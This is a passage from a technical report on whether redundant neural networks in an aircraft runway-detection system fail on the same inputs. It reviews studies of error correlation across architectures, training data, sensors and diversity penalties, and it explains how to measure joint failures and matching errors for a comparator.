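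As the table shows, using a different architecture reduced joint failures modestly. Both networks were wrong on 16.7 per cent of images when the base network was paired with Inception-V3, compared with 19.6 per cent when it was paired with a retrained copy. ViT-B/16 had the lowest correlation with the base network, but Inception-V3 had fewer joint failures because it was more accurate. Choosing the second network by lowest correlation would therefore not have minimised joint failures.

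Part of this effect may come from hyperparameters rather than topology. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that each topology needs hyperparameters suited to it, so pairs of models with different topologies usually differ in hyperparameters too. They also varied the training method and the data set, and errors differed most between models that differed in both.

Mania and colleagues examined a broader group of 66 ImageNet classifiers, including several well-known topologies, with an average accuracy of 75.6 per cent. Across 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. For two models of average accuracy, 85 per cent agreement implies an *r* of about 0.59. All 66 models were wrong on 4.7 per cent of the images, whereas no such images would be expected with independent errors.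 Some of these images may be mislabelled, but the models would also share any labelling mistakes they had learned from training data.

More accurate models are not necessarily less correlated. Mania and colleagues also ran an automatic search for topologies on CIFAR-10 and compared 20 of the resulting models, chosen at random. Their average accuracy was 96.8 per cent, and on average two models were both right or both wrong on 97.5 per cent of images. These averages imply that both models are wrong on about 2 per cent of images, roughly 19 times the rate for independent errors, and that *r* is again about 0.6. Errors were much rarer than on ImageNet, but a second network would still have prevented fewer than half of them.

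Adding a weaker network is usually even less useful. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that the larger the accuracy gap between two ImageNet models, the less often the weaker model is right when the better one is wrong. An ordinary small, simple backup network therefore tends to fail on the images where the main network fails, and on others too. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found exceptions, but mainly among models trained with a different method or on different data.

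It is also hard to predict which errors a new topology will remove. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 and a network from the EfficientNet family each tended to be more confident than the other on images that only it classified correctly, but these images were not concentrated in particular classes. An applicant with two topologies can therefore report a measured reduction in joint failures but may be unable to name the errors that the difference prevents, as the authorities expect applicants to do.

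### Neural networks as versions of one program

Some researchers have treated neural networks as a new form of multi-version programming. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) trained three topologies on the same 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested them on another 10,000. A small convolutional network made 109 errors, one with an additional convolutional layer made 89, and one with no convolutional layers made 155.

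The two convolutional networks were both wrong on 46 images. If their errors were independent, they would both have been wrong on about one image, so *r* is about 0.46. The small convolutional network and the one without convolutional layers were both wrong on 56 images. The pair with the more obvious difference in topology did worse in this test because the network without convolutional layers was less accurate.

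Machida repeated the test on 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs. The small convolutional network was wrong on 130 of them, and the network without convolutional layers was also wrong on 106 of those. On the 45 stop signs, however, the convolutional network made three errors and the generally weaker network made none. Stop signs matter more than most signs, so developers who looked only at the average over all classes could have rejected a useful second network. But three errors are too few to show that the advantage would hold on more images.

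Voting did not always help. Machida also combined the small convolutional network with a random forest and a support vector machine, which made 293 and 296 errors on the digits. These two weaker models could outvote the better one, and at least two of the three models were wrong on 193 images. By Machida's formula, the majority vote was therefore less reliable than the convolutional network alone.

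Doran and Reif tested the arrangement closest to a comparator, in which the system gives an output only if two networks agree. They also used MNIST, with networks that store each weight in one or two bits. One convolutional network misclassified 42 of 10,000 images. The second column of the table shows how many of those 42 images the partner network also misclassified, a number that can be derived from the published rates.

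| Partner network | Both wrong | Same wrong digit | Outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 160 errors | 25 | 19 | 158 |
| Convolutional network with more bits between layers, 49 errors | 24 | 21 | 46 |

The fully connected network has an entirely different topology, but it reduced undetected errors only slightly more than the closely related network did. It also blocked more than three times as many outputs, most of them correct answers from the first network. In both cases, when the two networks were both wrong, they usually chose the same wrong digit, which a comparator cannot detect. Doran and Reif described their implementations as naive and concluded that redundancy had limited success in reducing dangerous errors.

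*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combined three networks with different topologies, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, by voting. The combination was tested on traffic signs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Single networks lost much of their accuracy. The combination performed better, especially when the vote gave more weight to networks whose mistakes were less dangerous. For example, misreading a speed limit of 20 as 70 counts as worse than confusing two warning signs. This is evidence that the combination resists tampering better, but not that the networks' errors are independent in normal use.

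Machida (2025) rates the cost of multi-version machine learning as low and that of multi-version programming as high. The comparison is fair for development, where a second training run replaces a second team of programmers. It leaves out much of the cost in an aircraft, where each model also needs verification and computing capacity. The overview also states that the assumption of independent errors does not hold in practice.

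### Seven object detectors in a driving simulator

The runway models locate something in an image rather than choose a class. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors, which draw boxes around objects. Three of the detectors belonged to the YOLO family. They ran all seven on 2,000 images they had recorded from a camera on a simulated car. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

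An error could be a missed object or a false alarm. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects, averaged over the images. The table shows the results of Nagao and Machida pairing it with each of the other detectors.

| Partner for YOLOv8n | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 9.5% |
| SSD | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% | 13.8% |
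| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 19.3% |

Other YOLO versions gave little protection. This matters for runway detection because Bougacha and colleagues trained both YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 on LARD images. A developer who put one in each channel would nominally have two different topologies, but that combination reduced errors by only about a quarter in the simulator.

Pairs of less similar detectors often did better, but design did not reliably predict how well a pair would do. SSD has a different base network from the YOLO models, but it shared about as many errors with YOLOv8n as the other YOLO models did. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of base network, yet they were both wrong on only 8.7 per cent of objects. An engineer ranking these two pairs by their descriptions could easily have put them in the wrong order.

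The figures probably make some of the pairs look better than they are. If only one detector raises a false alarm, the measure counts it as an error that the other detector covers. The false alarm also increases the total number of objects in the calculation. A detector with many false alarms of its own can therefore lower the percentage of shared errors without finding any more real objects. For a landing system, developers would need separate counts for missed runways, false runways and misplaced corners.

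The pairs with the fewest shared errors also disagreed most often. YOLOv8n and FCOS differed on 19.3 per cent of objects, more than twice the percentage for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. A comparator would withhold the output in many of these cases, which would improve integrity but reduce availability. The experiment covers one simulated town, so its percentages do not apply to a runway approach.

### Models from different makers

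Airbus bought the A320's two types of flight control computer from separate suppliers. An applicant might do the same with two trained models and expect them to make different errors. The available evidence on this comes from language models rather than flight components, so it can show how models from different makers come to share errors, but not how often two runway detectors would.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a difference in vendor is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common earlier models and test against the same benchmarks. It describes a study by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same programming errors. In another study it describes, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than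 half as much as it would have if the models had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

It also reports a finding by Goel and colleagues that the errors of language models correlate more strongly as the models become more capable. If the same were true of vision models, improving both channels would bring less benefit than their individual error rates suggest. The image experiments neither confirm nor exclude this, because they compared models on different tasks. The correlation was about 0.6 both for ImageNet models that were wrong on a quarter of images and for CIFAR-10 models that were wrong on 3 per cent.

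*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Its method estimates, from output text alone, how similarly two models generate text. Models that generated text more similarly tended to fail together, even after controlling for similarity in meaning and ability. Groups of models chosen for low similarity agreed on the same wrong answer less often. The method works on text, so it would need to be adapted and retested for a model that outputs runway corners.

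The supply chains of vision models overlap in similar ways. Two suppliers may start from the same public weights, train on LARD and use the same framework. An applicant who relies on separate suppliers would therefore need to find out where each model's data, labels and starting weights came from, and repeat any measurement of shared errors whenever a supplier updates its model.

### Cost and observed effect

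The table compares the differences by what they require from the developer and by the experimental results. The correlations come from different tasks and are not predictions for an aircraft system.

| Difference | Added cost | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | One training run | Both wrong on 19.6% of ImageNet images, against 23.8% for one network; *r* about 0.77 |
| Moderate change of hyperparameters | A training run for each setting tried | Almost the same as a new initialisation |
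| Strong change of hyperparameters | More runs, often a less accurate model | *r* about 0.72; more disagreement but few joint failures removed |
| Related topology | Separate tuning and verification | YOLOv8n with YOLOv11n: both wrong on 14.5% of objects, against 19.4% for YOLOv8n alone |
| Less similar topology | Separate tuning, conversion and verification; more blocked outputs | *r* of 0.60 to 0.71 for the ImageNet pairs listed; YOLOv8n with a detector from outside the YOLO family: both wrong on 7.8% to 15.3% of objects, against 19.4% for YOLOv8n alone |
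| Different maker | Purchase, plus tracing of data and starting weights | Shared errors among language models; these results give no figure for flight components |

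## Varying training data, sensors and the training objective

Two networks with different topologies can still learn the same mistakes from the same labelled images. To remove these shared causes of error, developers have to give the second model different data, a different sensor or a different training objective. These changes usually cost more than changing the random seed. Some also make each model less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of a lower error correlation *r*.

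### Splitting one data set

The easiest way to give two models different data is to divide an existing set at random. Doran and Reif did this with the 60,000 MNIST training images. They trained two copies of the same convolutional network on 30,000 images each, added the copies' output scores and chose the digit with the highest total. They repeated the test for three versions of the network, which store weights and the signals between layers in one or two bits.

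| Network version | Trained on first half | Trained on second half | The two combined | One network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit signals | 99.42% | 99.56% | 99.57% | 99.58% |
| 1-bit weights, 2-bit signals | 99.41% | 99.44% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 2-bit weights, 2-bit signals | 99.45% | 99.30% | 99.57% | 99.61% |

In every row, the pair of networks did slightly worse than one network trained on all the images. Doran and Reif were encouraged by how close the results were, but they did not report how often both networks misread the same digit, which matters more for redundancy.

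Splitting the training data leaves each model with fewer examples. This reduced accuracy only slightly here because digits are simple and 30,000 examples are plenty. The version with one-bit weights and signals misclassified 42 of 10,000 test images after training on the full set, an average of 51 after training on half of it, and 459 after training on only 1,000 images. The loss is likely to be greatest for rare conditions. If a runway data set has 200 images of snow, each half gets about 100, and both models may perform poorly in snow. The split would then create a shared weakness that a single model trained on all the data might not have.

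Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of networks trained on separate halves of the training data. For automated driving, they estimated that direct statistical proof of better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, but that two subsystems with independent errors could reduce this to about 52 million in the best case. To test whether networks do err independently, they trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs, not traffic scenes.

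Training the networks on separate halves of the images lowered the correlation *r* from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 for the photographs. Average accuracy also fell, from 91.2 to 89.7 per cent for the letters and from 72.3 to 66.1 per cent for the photographs. A drop of that size is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues state that the networks with shared data also learned from only half of the images. The formula for the joint failure rate shows almost no benefit from the lower correlation. Both networks were wrong on about 6.5 per cent of the letters with either shared or separate data, and for the photographs the share rose from about 22 to 26 per cent with separate data.

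They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. With separate data, *r* was below 0.3 in the most uncertain group but at least 0.99 in the most certain one. When both networks were confident, they were nearly always both right or both wrong. A system that rejected low-confidence outputs would therefore tend to keep the errors the networks share.

Developers can also split the data by operating condition and train a specialist model for each. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe a trial with a small radio-controlled car. One network classified the car as being on a straight or in a corner and selected the model trained for that case. In initial offline tests this did significantly better than one general model, although the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist. Splitting the data this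 way may improve performance, but it provides no redundancy, because only one model is trained to steer through corners.

### Collecting a second data set

Collecting a second dataset from the same sources avoids the loss of examples. If a team renders another 50,000 images with the same simulator at newly sampled positions, the second model gets a full-sized set and the team does little extra work beyond running the simulator. This protects against chance gaps in the data, such as a first set with few approaches from the left. The simulator, the airports and the labelling rule stay the same, so any error in them can still affect both models.

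Two sets of training images can have the same gaps even if separate contractors gather them. Suppose a specification lists the distances, weather and lighting that the images must cover but does not mention closed runways, which airports mark with large crosses. Both contractors could meet the specification without including a closed runway, and both models may then guide the aircraft towards one. Inspectors who check the sets against the specification would not find the gap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise argues that combining several language models to produce software can restore independence for faults that the specification covers, but not for mistakes in the specification.

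Using different data sources for each model removes more causes of shared errors. Images from other airports show different surroundings and pavement, and a second simulator renders them with different software. A runway sign classifier discussed later uses two simulator data sets. Of these changes, only a second group of labellers with its own written rule addresses a wrong labelling rule. Each data set must still cover the whole operational design domain. If model A learns only from northern airports and model B only from southern ones, each model is poorly prepared for the other's region.

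New labels can be expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling a driving image by hand takes 5 to 90 minutes, or roughly €0.78 to €22.50 at German wages in 2019. At those rates, relabelling 100,000 images would cost between about €78,000 and €2.25 million. Marking four runway corners should cost close to the lower figure, since the upper one is for assigning every pixel to a class.

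The best evidence for using other sources comes from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. They found that among models of similar accuracy, pairs whose training differed more tended to be more accurate when combined. The model that differed most from their base network was a version of ALIGN, which had learned to match web images with their captions and had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. The two models were right on 76.5 and 75.5 per cent of ImageNet images individually, and on 83.4 per cent when combined. Both were therefore wrong on at most about 16.6 per cent of the images, unless averaging their outputs often turned two wrong answers into a right one.

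ALIGN differed from the base network in its images, labels and objective, so this result does not show which difference mattered most. CLIP, another model trained on captions, did better than the base network on man-made objects and worse on nature. An applicant can use this pattern to say specifically which errors the difference covers, which they could not do with a change of topology alone.

Data sets from different makers can also converge. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* found little diversity to exploit among the models it tested, which it tentatively attributes to convergence in training data, architectures and development pipelines.

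### Adding a different kind of sensor

A second network cannot recover information that the camera did not record. If low sun saturates the pixels at the far end of the runway, they all hold the maximum value, and no network can determine from them what is there. A second camera in another position may avoid the effect of a raindrop on the first camera's lens, but not the effects of fog or the sun. A sensor that works on a different physical principle can remove these shared causes of error.

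| Partner for the camera | How it works | Camera problems it avoids | Weaknesses of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sends radio waves and times the echoes | Darkness, glare, most fog | Coarse image, misleading reflections |
| Lidar | Sends laser pulses and times the echoes | Darkness, poor contrast | Fog, heavy rain and snow scatter the light |
| Radio landing guidance | Receives beams from transmitters beside the runway | Anything that spoils the image, including worn markings | Needs equipment at the airport; vehicles and buildings can distort the beams |
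| Satellite navigation | Calculates position from satellite signals | Anything that spoils the image | Jamming, false signals, wrong runway coordinates |

Radio guidance and satellite navigation can also work without a trained model, which removes every cause of shared failure that comes from training. Radar and lidar usually need a network to interpret their output, so the developers have to collect and label a second kind of data. They can get pictures of runways from satellite maps, but not radar images. The additional equipment also adds weight, uses power and needs maintenance.

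Some shared causes of error lie outside the sensors. If the navigation database puts the start of the runway in the wrong place, a camera channel and a satellite channel that both use this entry will be wrong in the same direction. A shared clock can have the same effect. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 72 metres per second, so if the clock makes both measurements appear 0.1 seconds newer than they are, both positions are wrong by about 7 metres and a comparator detects no difference. Similarly, if developers label radar images by copying the runway corners from the camera's data set, a wrong labelling rule affects both networks.

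There is little measured evidence. In the closest experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues projected three-dimensional models of handwritten digits onto flat images from five angles and gave each of five networks a different view. The average error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same images of letters. The digits were harder to classify than the letters, so the change of view may account for only part of this gap. On average, each network was wrong on 25 per cent of the digits. By the joint failure formula, two of them would both be wrong on about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent.

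Changing the view is more like adding a second camera than adding a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more from one another than views do.

Doran and Reif tested how a changed view affects a single network by rotating each of the 11 images of the digit 8 that it had misclassified through a full circle. The network recognised every image at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. However, a system in service could not select the angle this way, because it would not have the right answer to compare against.

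Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental vehicle, a modified golf cart, on which a lidar measures the distance to obstacles and a stereo camera checks the measurement. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not reveal which one is wrong, so the vehicle gave more weight to the lidar. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using sensors from different manufacturers in independent channels but warn against assuming that their failures are independent, and they give no measured correlation between the lidar and the camera. For now, the case for a different sensor depends mainly on physics. It is strong for darkness and glare, but it does not provide a joint failure rate.

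### Training networks to make different mistakes

Developers normally train each network to reduce its own loss. They can instead train two networks together and add a penalty for making the same mistake. Gottschalk and colleagues used a total loss of this form:

*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *λJ*

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the ordinary losses of the two networks, *J* is the penalty and *λ* is its weight. Whenever network 1 gets a training image wrong, the image adds −ln(1 − *q*) to the penalty, where *q* is the probability that network 2 gives to the same wrong answer. The same rule applies with the networks exchanged, and *J* is the average over all images. For example, if network 1 reads an O as a D, the image adds 2.3 when network 2 gives D a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when that probability is 0.1.

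For two networks that read letters, a penalty weight of about 7.5 worked best. The correlation fell from about 0.7 without the penalty to about 0.5 with it. The accuracy of the combined output rose from 93.5 per cent to nearly 94.5 per cent, although each network alone became slightly less accurate.

Heavier penalties did more harm than good. A weight of 200 reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91 per cent to roughly 72 per cent. Two networks that are each wrong on 28 per cent of images would both be wrong on 7.8 per cent even if their errors were uncorrelated. That is more than the 6.5 per cent or so on which two ordinary networks with a correlation of 0.71 were both wrong.

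Gottschalk and colleagues found the same trade-off with five networks:

| Weight of the penalty | Average correlation | Accuracy of single networks | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |

In another experiment, penalising the correlation directly produced negative correlations, but the combined networks improved even less. An applicant could therefore report an excellent correlation for a pair that performs worse than two ordinary networks.

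These figures may understate the value of *J* for a comparator because the penalty discourages identical wrong answers, and Gottschalk and colleagues did not count these separately from other joint errors.

### Why accurate networks gain little from penalties

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested such penalties on a larger scale, using 574 groups of three or four networks and four training methods that encourage or discourage differences between predictions. Encouraging differences improved 73 per cent of the groups of small networks. Of the 134 groups of large networks, 61 per cent became less accurate than ordinary groups and another 29 per cent showed no significant change. The trend was the same on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that differs somewhat from the original CIFAR-10 images.

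Large networks are confident and right on most images. They can differ on those images only if at least one becomes less certain or wrong. Ideally, training would make the networks differ only on inputs they would otherwise get wrong, but nobody can identify those inputs in advance. Abe and colleagues found that the penalty increased disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary group of networks would have classified correctly. In an aircraft, many of these disagreements could make a comparator block good outputs.

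A network that locates runway corners predicts numbers rather than classes, which may change the effect of penalising similarity between networks. Abe and colleagues found that large networks that predict numbers can benefit from such a penalty, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The penalty helps a system that averages its networks, but it can be harmful when each channel has to work alone.

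In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues explain how this cancellation can go wrong. They trained groups of networks to reduce the loss of their averaged output. The networks shifted their outputs in opposite directions, which made them look diverse without changing the average. This apparent diversity did not carry over to new data. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks trained this way classified 62.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 68.1 per cent for five trained separately.

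In a landing system, one model might place the runway 3 metres too far left and the other 3 metres too far right. The average would be correct, but neither channel would be accurate by itself, and the comparator would measure a difference of 6 metres.

Recent work has not reversed these findings. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of language models with negative correlation learning, an older family of penalties on similar outputs. The penalties made no significant difference on unfamiliar text compared with ordinary groups.

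Two other papers report more positive results, but on different problems. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) reports that penalizing similar internal features was effective for classifying measurements that change over time. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) encourages differences between parallel parts of a language model to reduce false statements. It treats correlation as the main factor controlling rare failures, which are closer to the aviation problem than average accuracy is. Both papers study combined outputs, but aircraft channels must also work separately.

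### Making networks work differently inside

A penalty on outputs conflicts with the requirement that both networks give the right answer. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, therefore applied one to the signals in the middle of the network, where there is more freedom to differ. They used this procedure:

1. Train the first network normally and then leave it unchanged.
2. While the second network trains, fit a linear formula that predicts its signals at a chosen layer from those of the first network.
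3. Penalise the second network according to how well the formula predicts them.

Tests of pairs of ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 measured shared error with Cohen's kappa, which equals *r* when both networks are equally accurate. Kappa fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer. The second network's accuracy fell slightly, from 94.7 per cent to between 94.3 and 94.6 per cent.

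By the joint failure formula, both networks were wrong on about 2.5 per cent of images in the best case, compared with 2.9 per cent for an ordinary pair. Internal difference therefore lowered shared error by about an eighth. But most of the joint failures remained even when the networks' signals were almost completely dissimilar at the chosen layer, so engineers cannot measure internal dissimilarity instead of counting joint errors. The result comes from ordinary test images and does not show what happens on unfamiliar ones.

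Later results are mixed. Yunis tested a penalty on internal similarity. On unfamiliar images, networks trained with the penalty substantially outperformed ordinary groups when a new, simple classifier was fitted to the networks' internal signals. With language models, none of the many variants Yunis tried improved on ordinary groups. The improvement on images may not carry over to aircraft in service, because an aircraft model would not receive a new classifier each time it met an unfamiliar condition.

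*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that choosing language models for low internal similarity did little to make their errors less correlated. The models were most alike internally on the problems they got wrong.

### Making networks use different evidence

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a training method meant to make networks depend on different parts of the input. The method uses the **input gradient**, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change a network's output. It penalises the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients. This value is 1 when both networks respond to the same changes in the image and 0 when the gradients are at right angles.

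In a demonstration, each training image contained a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, and any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit, the easiest clue. When the label depended on one of the other pictures, their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Two such networks would tend to fail together when the digit was misleading.

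The gradient penalty by itself mostly produced networks that relied on isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues had to add a second penalty, which kept the networks sensitive to changes that occur in natural images. After some further training, a set of eight networks covered all four pictures, with at least one network able to use each.

They also used the method to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals that had not contributed training data. The best of 12 ordinary models was right on 68.4 per cent of images. The gradient penalty raised this to 74.6 per cent, and the full method reached 82.5 per cent.

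These figures apply only if someone can pick the best model using labelled images from the new hospitals. The gradient penalty also produced models worse than the ordinary ones. An aircraft with two channels needs two good models, and its developers cannot select them using labels from conditions they did not foresee. Teney and colleagues did not measure how often two of the models failed on the same image.

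*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) proposes a training objective for small classifiers that share one fixed network and therefore tend to make similar decisions. The objective encourages them to behave differently on unfamiliar images. In an aircraft, this could help a comparator detect unfamiliar inputs, but an error in the shared network would still affect every classifier.

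### Testing on corrupted images

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, tested penalties under conditions closer to a dirty or wet camera lens. They trained groups of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and added lines, water drops, checkerboards or cloudy patterns to the test images. The lines alone reduced the accuracy of a single ordinary ResNet-50 from 75.9 to 35.0 per cent.

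Penalising similar predictions did not make the groups more resistant to these corruptions. A milder method, which gave the loss of the combined output a weight of 20 per cent and the networks' individual losses the rest, did better on three of the four. This method uses only a little of the joint training that Jeffares and colleagues found harmful, so the amount seems to matter.

Rosales and colleagues also tried to make the networks base their answers on different pixels. Training became unstable, and the one setting that worked for a while reached only 63.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary images.

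They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how widely the networks' answers varied on images that the group got wrong, but they did not report joint failure rates. For networks trained with a penalty on similar predictions, the value was 0.46 on ordinary images and 0.69 on images with lines. For three different topologies without a penalty, it was 0.51 and 0.77. The networks therefore agreed less on their mistakes when the images had lines. A comparator should catch a larger share of these errors, but it would then withhold guidance when the camera image is poor.

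## Measuring whether two models fail on the same inputs

Developers can test whether two models' errors are uncorrelated, as EASA suggests for items that must be independent, by running both on the same labelled images and counting how often both are wrong on the same image. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to collect enough independent trials from every operating condition, with labels that do not repeat the models' own mistakes.

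### The two-by-two table

Developers first decide what counts as wrong, for example a runway position more than 10 metres from the surveyed one. Each image then belongs in one of four cells. This invented test has 100,000 images:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 98,400 | 600 | 99,000 |
| **A wrong** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 99,200 | 800 | 100,000 |

The joint failure rate is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent. B is wrong on 0.8 per cent of all images, so if the errors were uncorrelated, it would be wrong on about 8 of A's 1,000 failures. It is wrong on 200 of them, a fifth. The error correlation is:

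*r* = (0.002 − 0.01 × 0.008) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.008 × 0.992) = 0.22

Papers use different denominators for joint failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* divides them by the cases in which at least one model is wrong. For models A and B, that gives 200 in 1,600, or 12.5 per cent. The same 200 images are 20 per cent of A's failures and 25 per cent of B's. An applicant can avoid confusion over the denominator by reporting all four counts (both models correct, only A wrong, only B wrong, and both wrong).

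Another common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same images and called the result error consistency:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 98.6 per cent of the images. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.99 × 0.992 + 0.01 × 0.008, or about 98.2 per cent. Kappa is therefore also about 0.22, although the observed agreement is only 0.4 percentage points above chance.

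In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain kappa in terms of copying. Two equally accurate models would have a kappa of 0.22 if one copied the other's success or failure on 22 per cent of images and erred independently on the rest.

When the models' failure rates differ, *r* is more useful than kappa for a safety calculation because the formula for the joint failure rate uses it directly. Geirhos and colleagues preferred kappa, but they wanted to know whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways.

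### When a low correlation means little

Because A and B have different failure rates, their *r* can't exceed 0.89. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) divides *r* by this maximum, which gives 0.24 for the table above.

A less accurate second model can also lower the error correlation without reducing joint failures. If B is wrong on 3,000 images instead of 800, but A and B still fail together on the same 200, the correlation falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested how often two language models accept the same false claim. In one comparison, pairs from different model families had a lower average error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.35 against 0.42), but jointly accepted slightly more of the false claims (8.9 per cent against 8.4).

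Kappa is also hard to estimate when the models are very accurate. If only one model makes errors during the test, kappa is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues found that small tests of nearly perfect classifiers tend to underestimate kappa, which makes the models look more independent than they are. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75 per cent, and no higher than 90. Developers of aircraft models cannot follow the advice on accuracy, so they need far more trials.

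If the developers tested models A and B on only 1,000 images, A would fail on about ten. B has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each of those, so the chance that it is right on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In that case, the test would show no joint failures and a correlation slightly below zero.

Klein and colleagues use a significance test: they simulate independent models with similar accuracies and check how often chance produces a kappa as large as the measured one. If it rarely does, the developers can reject independence. But a small test set may contain too few errors to reject independence even if the models' failures are dependent, so a safety case needs an upper limit on the joint failure rate instead.

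### When both models give the same wrong answer

A comparator blocks the output when two models are wrong in different ways, but not when they make the same mistake. If model A places the runway 12 metres too far left and model B 14 metres too far left, their outputs differ by only 2 metres. If B places it 11 metres too far right, they differ by 23 metres.

Suppose the comparator allows a difference of 4 metres, and the two models' outputs agree within that threshold in 150 of the 200 joint failures in the table. The comparator passes those 150 wrong positions and blocks the other 50. Another pair of models could have the same four counts in the table but only 10 matching errors, or 200. Correlation and kappa would be the same for all these pairs, because they depend only on whether each model is right or wrong on each input.

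Developers therefore need to count matching errors separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted them for multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two of the 71 language models tested were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random.

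Random choice is too low a baseline if models choose one wrong option more often than the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model picks each option. One of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few for a statistically significant result. Such baselines help explain why errors match, but the raw count of matching errors matters more for a safety case, because a comparator misses a matching error whether or not it is a coincidence.

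For positions, counting joint failures can miss dangerous cases. Suppose A is wrong by 12 metres and B by 9 metres in the same direction. B counts as right under the 10-metre limit, but the outputs differ by only 3 metres, which is within the comparator's 4-metre threshold, so the comparator passes A's wrong position. With this threshold, any error above 10 metres that passes must come with an error above 6 metres in the other model. Developers can therefore get an upper limit on the number of undetected errors by counting the inputs on which both models are wrong by at least 6 metres.

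They can also correlate the size and direction of the errors in metres. Kim and colleagues similarly correlated how far each model's numerical ratings of job applicants lay from a human's. This method uses every image, so it can reveal a shared bias before there are enough failures to count. But ordinary errors of a metre or so may have different causes from rare large ones, so a low correlation between ordinary errors does not rule out joint failures.

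### Disagreement and internal similarity

Measuring how often two models disagree requires no labels, but the images on which they agree include matching errors as well as correct answers. In the example, developers who saved money by labelling only the images on which the outputs differed would find none of the 150 errors that the comparator misses. A high disagreement rate may also just mean that one model is poor. When B's errors rose from 800 to 3,000 in the earlier example, the share of images on which exactly one model was wrong rose from 1.4 to 3.6 per cent, but the number of joint failures did not fall.

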